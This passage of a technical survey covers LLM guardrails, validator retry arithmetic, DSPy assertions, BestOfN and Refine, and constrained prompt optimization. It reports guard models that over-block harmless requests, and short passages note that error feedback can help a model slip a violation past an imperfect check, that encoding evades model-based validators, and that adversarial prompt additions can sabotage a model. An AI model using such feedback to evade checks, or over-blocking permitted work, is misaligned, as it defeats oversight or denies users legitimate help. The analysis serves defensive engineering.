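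Later tests by outsiders show how much a rail depends on the model that runs it. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tested a NeMo-style input rail on Vicuna-13b, a weak open model, and reported that the rail caught 51.9 percent of attacks, but that only 2.9 percent of the messages it flagged were attacks. Without the rail, Vicuna's own refusals caught 45.7 percent of attacks with far fewer false alarms.

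The results were much better with the stronger GPT-4o mini. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) rates checks by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a check both catches most of its targets and raises few false alarms. NeMo Guardrails scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on five sets of attacks, and between 0.64 and 0.99 on five sets that test whether a system stays usable.

The most recent test was in security operations, where a model reads computer logs that attackers can write to. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) used the toolkit's default rails with slightly changed wording. The input rail caught 94.5 percent of 200 attacks and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

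Attacks may be so rare that, even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about half of the messages the rail blocks are harmless. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 messages contain 100 attacks. The rail catches about 95 of them and also blocks about 100 harmless messages. The true false alarm rate could also be several times higher, since the estimate is based on a single error.

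The checks also take time. A request that passes every rail requires three model calls in a row, for the input check, the answer and the output check. On a single Apple computer running a 14-billion-parameter model, the median time was 14.14 seconds.

Other models trade off the two kinds of error very differently. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful and half harmless. The table shows six of the general-purpose models.

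| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags almost everything, so it looks like one of the safest choices if one reads only the first column. Hu also tested four dedicated guard models. They raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items outside their documented categories. *TRACE* (2026) found a similar spread among 18 guard models, some of which blocked large amounts of safe content.

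The balance also shifts with the subject matter. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guard models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. The small guard model Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 98.6 percent of the risky queries and 7.4 percent of the harmless questions. OpenAI's moderation model blocked 46.0 percent and 0.2 percent, respectively.

A false alarm can make an agent abandon a task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and similar systems, reports that Llama Guard raised false alarms in 2.68 percent of cases at the perception stage and 18.39 percent at the planning stage. Another guard, EMBGuard, raised them in 26.76 percent of cases at the planning stage. With EMBGuard, the agent completed 45.15 percent of its safe tasks, compared with 61.87 percent without any guard.

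Company policies are also hard to check because their rules often refer to one another. A refund policy might allow store credit after 30 days, except for faulty goods, unless the customer has already had a replacement. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested guard models that accept a written policy as part of their input. The models did well only on the simplest of three levels, and their performance fell sharply once rules depended on one another. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by writing the dependencies in code and asking the model only about single facts, such as whether the customer describes a fault.

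Attackers can also evade model-based validators by disguising what a text means, for example by encoding it.

### The arithmetic of retries

After a rejection, many applications simply call the model again. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's outputs violate a rule. The validator catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good outputs. A single attempt then has three possible results:

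- The application releases a violation in 0.10 × 0.10, or 1.0 percent, of requests.
- It releases a good output in 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent.
- The validator rejects the output in the remaining 13.5 percent.

If every attempt is independent of the others, each retry divides the rejected requests in the same proportions:

| Attempts allowed | Violation released | Good output released | Nothing released |
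|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 85.5% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 1.14% | 97.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.15% | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 1.16% | 98.8% | 0% |

The share of requests that end in a violation rises with retries because each retry is another chance for a violation to slip past the validator. With unlimited attempts, the share reaches 1.16 percent, which is the chance that a single attempt contains a violation and still passes (0.010) divided by the chance that it passes at all (0.865). Retries release more outputs, but the share of released outputs with violations is 1.16 percent however many attempts the application allows.

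In general, let p be the share of outputs that violate the rule, m the share of violations the validator misses, and f the share of good outputs it wrongly rejects. With unlimited independent retries, the share of requests that end in a violation is:

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

False rejections matter because they force extra attempts on requests that had already produced a good answer. If Llama-3.1-8B were the validator and had the same error rates on this rule as in Hu's test, a single attempt would release a violation in only 0.8 percent of requests, which is better than the example above. But it would also reject most good outputs. With unlimited retries, an average request would take about seven attempts, and 5.3 percent of requests would end in a violation. With GPT-5.4 mini's error rates, 1.9 percent of requests would end in a violation with one attempt and 2.3 percent with unlimited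 retries.

If the validator is exact, m is zero and the formula gives zero, so the application can retry as often as it likes without releasing a violation. For Rule 3, retries affect only the cost and the chance of getting an answer.

Real retries aren't independent, mainly because some requests are harder than others. In an extreme case with the same 10 percent average, one request in ten always produces a violation and the other nine never do. The validator again misses 10 percent of violations, independently on each attempt. With one attempt, a violation is still released for 1.0 percent of all requests. With up to four attempts, this rises to 3.4 percent, because the validator has up to four chances to miss a violation on each difficult request. With unlimited attempts, it reaches 10 percent, which is as bad as having no validator.

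If the model instead produces the same text on every retry and the validator returns the same result, the violation rate stays at 1.0 percent, and the application never gets an answer to the requests whose outputs the validator rejects.

Adding the error message to the prompt for the next attempt, as Guardrails AI and some DSPy programs do, changes the odds again because it gives the model new information. This helps the model fix a plain mistake, such as a missing field. If the validator is imperfect, it can also help the model produce a violation that the validator misses. For example, after a message that the note contains a surname, the model might replace "the Hendersons" with "the family at number 14". Allowing only a few attempts before handing the output to a person limits both problems.

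### Schema failures in nine models

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (October 2026) measured the effects of retries and simple repairs on the outputs of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models available in August 2026. To answer a question, each model identified the people, places or things involved, gathered facts about them, and then wrote an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema, given only in the prompt. Pydantic validated the output, and after a failure the model got up to three more attempts with the error message added.

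Across all models, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts (28.2 percent) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the failures, and without it the failure rate was 9.3 percent. The table shows the results under the standard schema and prompt.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure | Its share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON | 61.2% |
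| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema returned instead of data | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text too long | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier breaks the pattern | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier breaks the pattern | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text too long | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier breaks the pattern | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier breaks the pattern | 88.9% |

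Chat programs display code between code fences, which are lines of three backticks. A code fence in the output makes it invalid JSON, even if the data inside are correct. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Sonnet 4.6 failed at similar rates but for three different reasons, so a developer could not tell from the rates alone what to repair.

Removing the fence fixed only 327 of the 681 fenced outputs, or 48.0 percent. The other 354 contained a second violation, usually a text that was too long. The repair worked for 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs but only 290 of Haiku's 640. Counting the repaired outputs as valid lowers the overall failure rate from 28.2 to 20.0 percent.

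Retries worked better. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all three steps, and seven of the nine models completed every run. Haiku completed 142 of 166 but needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, compared with three for a run without errors.

Haiku's retries were also far from independent draws. All 475 first attempts contained a code fence and failed. After an error message, 240 passed on the second attempt, and 451 had passed by the fourth. In each of the other 24 cases, one field exceeded its length limit on every attempt.

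The error messages probably made this worse. A parser stops when it meets a code fence, so its message mentioned the invalid JSON but not the length. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received the message about length only once before its attempts ran out. Of all the retry messages in the study, 32.2 percent reported a parsing error but left out another violation in the same output. The paper suggests removing the fence first, validating what remains, and building the message from that result, but it did not test whether this would reduce retries.

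For Sonnet 4.6, the most effective repair was to raise the length limits in the schema. Its long texts exceeded their limits only slightly. For example, some notes had 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When the same 178 stored outputs were checked against a schema with higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. Raising a limit makes sense only if the old one was arbitrary. If a database column can hold only 250 characters, the developer has to shorten the text or change the column.

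The study measured only whether outputs matched their schemas, not whether the answers were right. Its validators were also code that ran exact checks. Using a model as the validator for retries would add the risk calculated above.

### Repairs that change the meaning

Removing a code fence doesn't change the data, but many other automatic repairs change the output's meaning, and the changed output then passes the check.

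In the nine-model study, the identifier "888_7th_avenue", for a building whose name is its street address, failed because the pattern required a letter at the start. "building_888_7th_avenue" would match the pattern, but several other forms would too, and the task did not specify which to use. If a repair program picked one form in the first step and the model used another in the second, the facts about the building would no longer be connected to it.

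Numbers are riskier to repair. In a fast-food example from Guardrails AI's documentation, a validator limits each quantity to between 1 and 10 and is set to "fix" violations. If a customer orders 12 portions of fries, no permitted value is correct. If the validator substitutes the nearest one, the order looks valid but the kitchen makes only 10. The fix for Rule 3 has the same weakness. If a user has talked the agent into a 1,000-dollar refund, the fix reduces it to a normal-looking 60 dollars and so hides an obvious warning sign, much as a mask can.

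Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cutting a note to fit a length limit might turn "Refund approved only if the kettle comes back" into "Refund approved". Guardrails AI describes a validator that removes sentences a model flags as hallucinated. If it wrongly removes a warning or an exception, the remaining advice may be false, even though each sentence left was accurate in its original context.

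The "filter" action creates a related risk in structured data. If the library removes a rejected amount from a refund call, the result depends on how the payment program handles a missing amount. A program that refunds the full price by default would then issue a full refund.

Guardrails AI can replace personal data such as names and email addresses with placeholders. For a short greeting, it shows the edited text and then reports that validation has passed, meaning that the validator found nothing more to replace. In the refund note, the repair might hide the name "Henderson" but leave "at number 14", which still identifies the family. It might also remove the customer's own name, which the company needs. An application should keep the original output, record every change and validate the edited version again, including against the rules for other fields.

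### Outputs that take effect before the check ends

An output check fully protects users only if it finishes before they see the output. Many applications stream replies to reduce waiting, showing each part as soon as the model produces it. By default, OpenAI's separate guardrail library finishes every check before showing anything. If the developer turns streaming on, the output checks run while the user is reading, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content may appear briefly before a check stops it. The software can then remove the text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

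A compromise is to check the reply in pieces. NeMo Guardrails normally validates the whole response, but in streaming mode it checks one chunk at a time, according to NVIDIA. Guardrails AI's validators wait by default for about a sentence of text before running, according to the library's *Streaming*. Checking in pieces shortens the wait but gives the validator less context. For example, a validator that checks each sentence separately could accept both sentences of the reply "Your neighbor at number 14 had the same fault. He was in hospital when his kettle arrived," because neither reveals much without the other.

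Streaming also limits how the software can handle a failure. Guardrails AI supports only two of its actions during streaming, noop and exception. It cannot re-prompt the model for a new version of a paragraph that is already half displayed.

Tool calls need a stricter order than displayed text, because removing text from the screen does not undo a payment. The application should wait for the complete call, run every check and only then send the money. Koutidis and colleagues designed their security system this way. The model may choose only from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or stopping a program, and it never writes the command itself. Ordinary code checks that the action is on the list and that each argument has the right form, builds the command from a template, and scans it for forbidden programs and characters before anything runs. However, an address in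 the right form can still belong to a customer instead of an attacker. The guardrails also add too much delay for the system to control actions in real time, so Koutidis and colleagues recommend running it with a person involved or with delayed actions.

Retries are dangerous once an action has taken place. Suppose the agent issues the 60-dollar refund and then writes a confirmation that an output rail rejects. Retrying only the confirmation is harmless, but if the application restarts the whole run, the agent may issue the refund again. Payment systems commonly prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code attached to each intended payment. If a second request has the same key, the system returns the result of the first one and sends no more money. The application has to create the key before the first attempt and reuse it in every retry, because if the model generated a new one each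 time, the payment system would treat every repeat as a separate refund.

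## Turning assertions into prompts: DSPy

Retrying a rejected output takes another model call, and the next request can fail in the same way. DSPy, an open-source Python framework, can also apply a check before deployment, while it is choosing the prompt. In 2023, researchers added Assertions, a feature that let developers write a rule once and use it both to validate outputs and to guide the prompt optimizer.

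### How DSPy compiles a program

Developers often write prompts as long strings of instructions and examples, which they adjust by trial and error. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the framework, proposed generating them from a program instead. The developer starts with a signature, which declares the inputs and outputs of a model call. For the refund agent, it could look like this:

```python
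propose_refund = dspy.Predict(
    "conversation, amount_paid: float -> action, amount: float, note"
)
```

`Predict` is the basic module, a piece of code that wraps a model call. It builds a prompt from the signature, sends it to the model and returns the declared fields. Another module, `ChainOfThought`, prompts the model to give its reasoning before the answer. A program can combine modules with ordinary Python code, for example to search the returns policy before proposing a refund.

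The developer also supplies a metric, a function that scores the program's outputs. For refunds, it might return 1 if the action and amount match what an experienced employee decided, and 0 otherwise. An optimizer takes the program, the metric and some training inputs, and searches for a version that scores higher. DSPy calls this compiling. According to DSPy's *Optimizers*, an optimizer can change the instructions, the worked examples in the prompt, or the model's weights. It returns a new copy of the program and leaves the original unchanged.

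BootstrapFewShot, one of the simplest optimizers, generates its own worked examples. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes the procedure:

1. Copy the program to serve as the teacher, or use a stronger model that the developer supplies. The program that will receive the examples is called the student.
2. Run the teacher on each training example, after removing that example from the teacher's own prompt.
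3. Score the result with the metric.
4. If the result passes, store the inputs and outputs of every module in that run.
5. Put up to four stored runs into each module's prompt, and add unprocessed training examples up to a total of 16.

A more thorough version repeats this with the training data in different orders. By default it produces 16 candidate programs and returns the one with the highest score on a validation set. If the developer doesn't supply a validation set, it reuses the training data, so the winning score may be partly luck. MIPROv2, another optimizer, also has a model draft new instructions, then tests combinations of instructions and examples on small batches. In an informal run that DSPy reports, MIPROv2 raised a question-answering agent's score from 24 to 51 percent.

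The developer can save the compiled program as a plain-text JSON file and read the chosen instructions and examples. The metric isn't part of the deployed program, so it cannot catch rules the model breaks in use.

Any fault in the metric also affects the search. If the metric relies on a model to grade runs, some bad runs pass by luck, and the optimizer saves them as examples for the student to imitate.

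### Assert and Suggest

Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, added two statements that check a rule at any step of a program. In the refund agent, they could look like this:

```python
dspy.Assert(call.amount <= amount_paid, "Refund must not exceed the payment.")
dspy.Suggest(len(call.note) <= 250, "Keep the note to 250 characters.")
```

Each statement has a condition and an error message. Let r be the number of retries so far and R the maximum. The program then follows these rules:

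| Condition | Retries so far | Assert | Suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Any | Set r to 0 and continue | Set r to 0 and continue |
| False | r < R | Add 1 to r and retry | Add 1 to r and retry |
| False | r ≥ R | Raise an error and halt | Log a warning, set r to 0 and continue |

The default for R was 2, which allowed three attempts. If the agent proposed 90 dollars for the 60-dollar kettle on all three, Assert would stop the program before it reached the payment code. A Suggest with the same condition would log a warning and pass the 90 dollars on.

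On each retry, the prompt includes the failed output and the error message. In an example from DSPy's documentation, a program must identify an actress who once played Ophelia, and its first search query exceeds a limit of 100 characters. After the retry, the query is "actress Ophelia RSC Hamlet" and "actress The Shore". A developer can also send the program back to an earlier module, which helps when a poor search query has caused a poor answer.

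Even Assert can let a violation through if it uses a model to check its condition. Developers can also replace the error handler. One handler that Singhvi and colleagues provide logs an Assert's error instead of raising it, so the program continues despite the violation.

### Using one rule in three ways

Besides triggering retries at run time, an assertion can improve the teacher's examples. A metric that checks only the final answer may accept a run with a faulty intermediate step. For instance, the teacher might propose the right refund after looking up the wrong policy, and the optimizer would then save the bad lookup as an example. With assertions, the teacher retries the bad step first, and the optimizer saves the corrected run.

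Singhvi and colleagues write that this guarantees that every generated example follows the rules. That is true for Assert if its condition is correct, but their experiments mainly used Suggest, which lets a teacher continue after it runs out of retries. A run that violates a rule could therefore still become an example unless the metric or another filter rejected it.

When the teacher fails a check and then corrects its output, the optimizer can also save the failed attempt, the error message and the correction as a worked example, which the paper calls a counterexample. A prompt for the refund agent might show a 90-dollar refund, the message that it exceeds the payment, and the 60-dollar refund that replaced it. The student may then avoid the same mistake without a retry.

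Filtering examples and adding counterexamples change only the prompt, so the deployed program has no check. If the model still proposes 90 dollars, nothing in DSPy stops it. Singhvi and colleagues consider the lack of retries an advantage because the student needs no extra model calls. Giving up the check may be worthwhile for a preference, such as keeping a note short. For Rule 3, which limits a refund to what the customer paid, it would mean replacing an exact comparison with a few examples.

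### The 2023 experiment

Singhvi and colleagues tested these uses on four tasks built on HotPotQA, a collection of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The tasks were to answer the questions, write longer answers with citations, write quiz choices in JSON, and write tweets. GPT-3.5 Turbo was both teacher and student. The optimizer used 300 questions for training and 300 for validation, and another 500 formed the test set.

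In the question-answering task, the program searched Wikipedia twice before answering. It had two suggestions, that each query be under 100 characters and that it differ from earlier queries. The table gives the test results in percent.

| Strategy | Assertions during compilation | Assertions at run time | Suggestions passed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | No | 66.2 | 41.6 |
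| Compiled | No | No | 63.4 | 40.4 |
| Compiled with assertions | Yes | No | 71.6 | 46.2 |
| Run-time retries | – | Yes | 88.0 | 43.0 |
| Compiled with assertions, plus run-time retries | Yes | Yes | 91.6 | 45.4 |

Compiling without assertions did not make the model follow the suggestions more often. The drop from 66.2 to 63.4 percent could be chance, since the rate on the validation questions rose from 66.3 to 71.3 percent. Compiling with assertions helped, but 28.4 percent of the checks still failed on the test set. Retries raised compliance much more, even without worked examples in the prompt.

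With every technique turned on, 8.4 percent of the checks still failed. Ordinary code tested both conditions, so the program could detect these failures, but Suggest let it continue after the last retry, where Assert would have raised an error. A mask could have prevented all violations of the length limit if the researchers had used an open model.

The differences in correct answers are small. Compiling with assertions did 5.8 points better than compiling without them, only slightly more than chance might produce with 500 questions.

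Worked examples were much more effective at teaching a format. In the quiz task, run-time retries raised the share of valid JSON from 37.6 to 98.8 percent, but ordinary compilation reached 100 percent without any checks. The paper's abstract reports that outputs passed constraints up to 164 percent more often, a relative increase that probably refers to the gain from retries.

Following more rules didn't always make the answers better. In the citation task, the share of citations that matched their sources rose from 78.8 percent at baseline to 91.8 percent with every technique turned on. The share of responses that contained the correct answer fell from 60.2 to 55.4 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

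A model judged whether the citations were faithful, so its mistakes affect both the retries and the reported score. The tweet task used a model in the same way, and the paper's code for it contains what looks like a bug. The faithfulness check is supposed to compare a tweet with the retrieved passages, but the code passes the text "N/A" instead. If the experiment ran this code, the model had no source to check the tweet against.

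### When rules compete

The tweets had to contain the correct answer, stay within 280 characters, have no hashtags, be engaging and be faithful to the sources. Singhvi and colleagues ran the task with a full instruction that mentioned these requirements and with a short one that asked only for a tweet answering the question. The table shows the percentage of test tweets that met two of the requirements.

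| Strategy | No hashtags, full instruction | Engaging, full instruction | No hashtags, short instruction | Engaging, short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.8 | 32.2 | 3.0 | 36.4 |
| Run-time retries | 67.6 | 36.4 | 49.6 | 41.0 |
| Compiled | 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.6 |
| Compiled with assertions | 95.0 | 73.0 | 97.4 | 2.6 |
| Compiled with assertions, plus run-time retries | 96.2 | 85.0 | 41.0 | 60.2 |

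With the full instruction, compiling with assertions raised the share of engaging tweets from 2.0 to 73.0 percent, while the share without hashtags fell from 100 to 95.0 percent. With the short instruction, the same change nearly eliminated hashtags but reduced the share of engaging tweets from 46.6 to 2.6 percent.

Singhvi and colleagues call these conflicting suggestions. In one of their examples, a plain tweet about the Treaty of Trianon has no hashtags but fails the engagement check. A livelier version passes that check but ends with the hashtag "#HistoryUnveiled".

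The two rules are compatible, though. In the best run, 96.2 percent of tweets had no hashtags and 85.0 percent were engaging, so at least 81.2 percent met both rules. But some of the compiled prompts led the model to follow one rule at the expense of the other.

The overall quality score helps explain this. A tweet scores 0 if it lacks the correct answer or is too long. Otherwise, its score is the average of all five checks. A dull tweet without hashtags and an engaging tweet with one both score 0.8 if they pass the other checks. Maximizing this average doesn't favor either tweet, so the outcome may depend on which examples the optimizer happens to find.

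A small drop in compliance with one rule can be worth accepting for a better tweet, but not in a payment system. If an optimizer made the refund notes much friendlier but lowered compliance with Rule 3 from 100 to 95 percent, the average score could improve even though one refund in 20 would exceed what the customer paid.

Retries can also alternate between breaking one rule and breaking another. Eshghie (2025), in *Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime*, had GPT-4.1 nano write a tweet of under 100 characters with the words "GAN", "generator" and "discriminator". The first attempt was too long. The second dropped a required word, and the third restored it but was too long again. Each error message included only the rule that the latest attempt had broken.

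Eshghie's software detects such a loop and asks a model to write a new instruction from the full history and all the rules. In this case, the instruction essentially stated both rules together, and the next tweet satisfied them. That was a single preliminary example, and Eshghie did not test whether putting every rule in the first error message would have worked as well.

Compliance also falls as the number of constraints grows. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted a curve to results from several models, in which compliance was 93.0 percent with one constraint and fell by about 5 percent of its value with each additional one, to 75 percent with five. Retries and self-correction let the models handle one or two more constraints and then stopped helping, because a model tended to repeat the same failure. A separate planning step made no difference.

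### BestOfN and Refine

DSPy's documentation now describes Assertions as "deprecated and NOT supported" and tells developers to use the Refine module. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, Refine and a simpler module, BestOfN, replaced Assert and Suggest as of version 2.6.

Both modules replace the assertion with a reward function, which takes the inputs and output of a call and returns a number. A metric may have much the same form, but DSPy's *Built-in module variants* distinguishes them by purpose, with rewards used to select an output at run time and metrics used to select a program during compilation.

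The developer gives BestOfN a module, a maximum number of attempts N, a reward function and a threshold. BestOfN then works as follows:

1. Run a copy of the module at a temperature of 1.0, whatever the model's usual setting. A new identifier for each attempt prevents DSPy from reusing a stored answer.
2. Score the output with the reward function.
3. Return the output immediately if its score is at or above the threshold.
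4. Otherwise, keep the output with the highest score so far and try again.
5. After N attempts, return the highest-scoring output, even if it is below the threshold.

The last step fails open, meaning that BestOfN returns an output even if no attempt passes. Suppose the reward for a refund is 1 if the amount is no more than the customer paid and 0 otherwise. For the 60-dollar kettle, the agent proposes refunds of 90 dollars, then 120, then 80. All three score 0, and BestOfN returns the 90-dollar refund because a later attempt replaces an earlier one only if it scores higher.

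The application also receives no sign that the refund failed. DSPy's source code returns the output without its score and doesn't log a warning, which Suggest at least did. A developer who wants the program to fail closed should check the result again:

```python
agent = dspy.BestOfN(
    module=propose_refund, N=3, reward_fn=within_payment, threshold=1.0
)
call = agent(conversation=text, amount_paid=60.0)
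if call is None or call.amount > 60.0:
    raise ValueError("No refund within the payment")
```

A reward function can also return negative infinity for any output that breaks a strict rule. In the current source code, such an output never replaces the initial empty result, so BestOfN returns nothing if every attempt breaks the rule. But this behavior isn't a documented guarantee, so the explicit check is safer.

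Refine adds feedback between attempts. After a failed attempt, it gives a model the program's source code, each module's inputs and outputs, the score, the threshold and the reward function's source code. The model writes advice for each module, and the next attempt receives it as an extra input called a hint. The developer doesn't have to write error messages, but Refine makes an extra model call after each failed attempt except the last.

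Because the reward function can contain all the rules, the model that writes the advice can take them all into account at once, which might prevent some of the loops that Eshghie describes. However, it receives only the latest attempt. The reward function's source code also shows exactly what the check covers, so the advice, like an error message, can help the model get around an imperfect check.

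Like BestOfN, DSPy's Refine returns the best attempt when none reaches the threshold. The four options differ in these ways:

| Option | What the next attempt receives | Result after the last failure | Closed or open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert (deprecated) | The failed output and the developer's message | Error | Closed, with the default error handler |
| Suggest (deprecated) | The failed output and the developer's message | Last output, with a logged warning | Open |
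| BestOfN | Nothing new | Highest-scoring output | Open |
| Refine | Advice from a model | Highest-scoring output | Open |

Both current modules also have a setting called `fail_count`, which limits the number of attempts that can crash, for example because the model's server returns an error. It does not limit rule violations. According to DSPy's tutorial, a value of 1 raises an error after the first failure, but in the current source code a crash on the first attempt does not raise one. A value of 0 has the same effect as the default, N. The code also lowers the stored limit after each crash and never resets it, so crashes in earlier calls reduce the number allowed in later ones.

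Other software has kept the hard stop and added better records. *Harness as an Asset* (2026) names DSPy Assertions as the closest precedent for part of its framework for safety-critical engineering. Each of the framework's verdicts includes the rule's identifier and an error trace, whereas BestOfN doesn't give the application even a pass or fail. These details are meant to let a company use the verdict as evidence of compliance with standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronics in cars.

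DSPy's developers now recommend ordinary code for rules that must hold. In AI Engineer's *Separate the AI Task from Its Implementation* (2026), Maxime Rivest showed a program that extracts the tax from farm invoices. If the amount is negative, the program raises an error so a person can review the invoice. The check is outside the model calls, so it still applies after an optimizer changes their prompts or the developer switches to another model. DSPy's *Flex* describes an experimental module whose entire source code an optimizer can rewrite, so the check also has to stay outside any code the optimizer may edit.

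## Searching for prompts under explicit limits

In the 2023 tweet experiment with DSPy Assertions, the score was an average of several checks, so the optimizer could offset a loss on one rule with a gain on another. Newer optimizers search more efficiently, but most still maximize a single score. A developer who wants a separate limit for each rule has to build those limits into the search.

### How GEPA improves a prompt

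GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimizer that is now part of DSPy. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it to learn from written records of what went wrong as well as from scores. The search starts with a pool that contains only the developer's original prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a small random batch of training tasks and record the traces, meaning the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
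3. Score each run and collect any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. Give a model the prompt, traces, scores and feedback, and have it diagnose the failures and write a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the score does not improve.
6. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If a program contains several prompts, GEPA rewrites one at a time. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which applies GEPA to teams of agents, adds a check that keeps the original prompts unless the new ones score higher on 25 validation examples.

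In step 1, GEPA finds the prompts that lead on at least one validation example, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every example, and picks one of the rest, favoring those that lead on many examples. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always built on the prompt with the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. Across six tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GRPO raised it to 48.9, although GRPO did better on competition mathematics. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

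The gain was much smaller on IFBench, the task closest to rule-following. IFBench tests whether outputs obey checkable instructions about format and content. Qwen3's score rose from 36.9 to 38.6, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 47.8 to 52.7.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a prompt fail. The resulting prompt, which included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, cut GPT-5 mini's score on a mathematics contest from 76 to 10 percent. The score fell mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in its answer, even though the instruction had barely changed. A developer therefore can't judge a prompt by reading it and has to measure how often it leads to violations.

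### Four ways to add a rule

*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) points out that, despite its name, GEPA optimizes a single objective. GEPA's Pareto selection compares prompts across examples, not across rules.

Suppose the refund company wants to limit violations of Rule 4, which keeps other people's private information out of the note. Prompt A handles 80 percent of test conversations correctly but breaks Rule 4 in 12 percent. Prompt B handles 74 percent correctly and breaks the rule in 4 percent. The company's limit is 5 percent, so only B is acceptable. In optimization terms, the share of conversations handled correctly is the reward, the share that breaks the rule is the cost, and the 5 percent limit is the threshold.

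The developer can write the limit as an instruction and leave the search unchanged. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) tried this with an airline agent allowed up to 105 percent more tool calls than a reference solution. With the limits supplied as fixed text, the agent used 206.6 percent more. It also transferred fewer customers to human staff than under the original prompt, so it may have obeyed the limit on transfers at the expense of the limit on tool calls.

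**Subtracting a fixed penalty.** The optimizer can instead maximize the reward minus a weight times the cost. The choice of weight then decides which prompt wins:

| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | B |

This calculation doesn't use the 5 percent limit, so a weight of 0.5 selects A whether the company tolerates violations in 5 percent of conversations or in 1 percent. The developer could work out that the weight must exceed 0.75, but only after measuring both prompts, and the next pair may need a different weight.

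*CAPO* (Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization), by Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), uses a fixed penalty to keep prompts short. Dong and colleagues use the same acronym for a different method, Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization, which adjusts its weights during the search.

A weighted score can also miss good compromises. Suppose prompt C has a reward of 0.76 and a cost of 0.08. If the company relaxed its limit to 10 percent, C would be the best acceptable prompt. But C never gets the highest weighted score, because A beats it at every weight below 0.75 and B beats it at every weight above 0.5. In *CRAFT*, Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) call the practical result scalarization collapse. When they tried three different weights for accuracy and prompt length, the searches often covered only a narrow part of the possible trade-offs.

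**Keeping a Pareto set.** One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every prompt that no other prompt dominates. A, B and C are all in it, so the developer can compare them after the search and choose without setting a weight. Kumar and colleagues' optimizer keeps such a set, using one component to write more accurate prompts and another to write shorter ones. The choice still depends on limited data, and Büssing and colleagues warn that a prompt in the set during development may be dominated on new test data.

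Every prompt in a Pareto set can violate a cost threshold, because dominance only compares prompts with one another. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the search has found three prompts with rewards of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75 and costs of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.07. None dominates another, and all three exceed the threshold.

A search with this result may still have tried an acceptable prompt and discarded it, because in practice optimizers keep only a few prompts, spread across the range of trade-offs. If the search had kept every undominated prompt, the result would mean that it never tried an acceptable one, since any prompt that dominates an acceptable prompt does at least as well on every measure and is therefore acceptable too.

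**Setting a threshold.** The developer can also set a limit and look for the prompt with the highest reward among those that meet it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, do this for a fixed list of candidates. In each round, their method tests the remaining prompts and ranks those that appear to meet the limit by reward. It ranks the others below them by how close they come to meeting it, then drops the lowest-ranked prompts. With a 10 percent limit, this method could find C.

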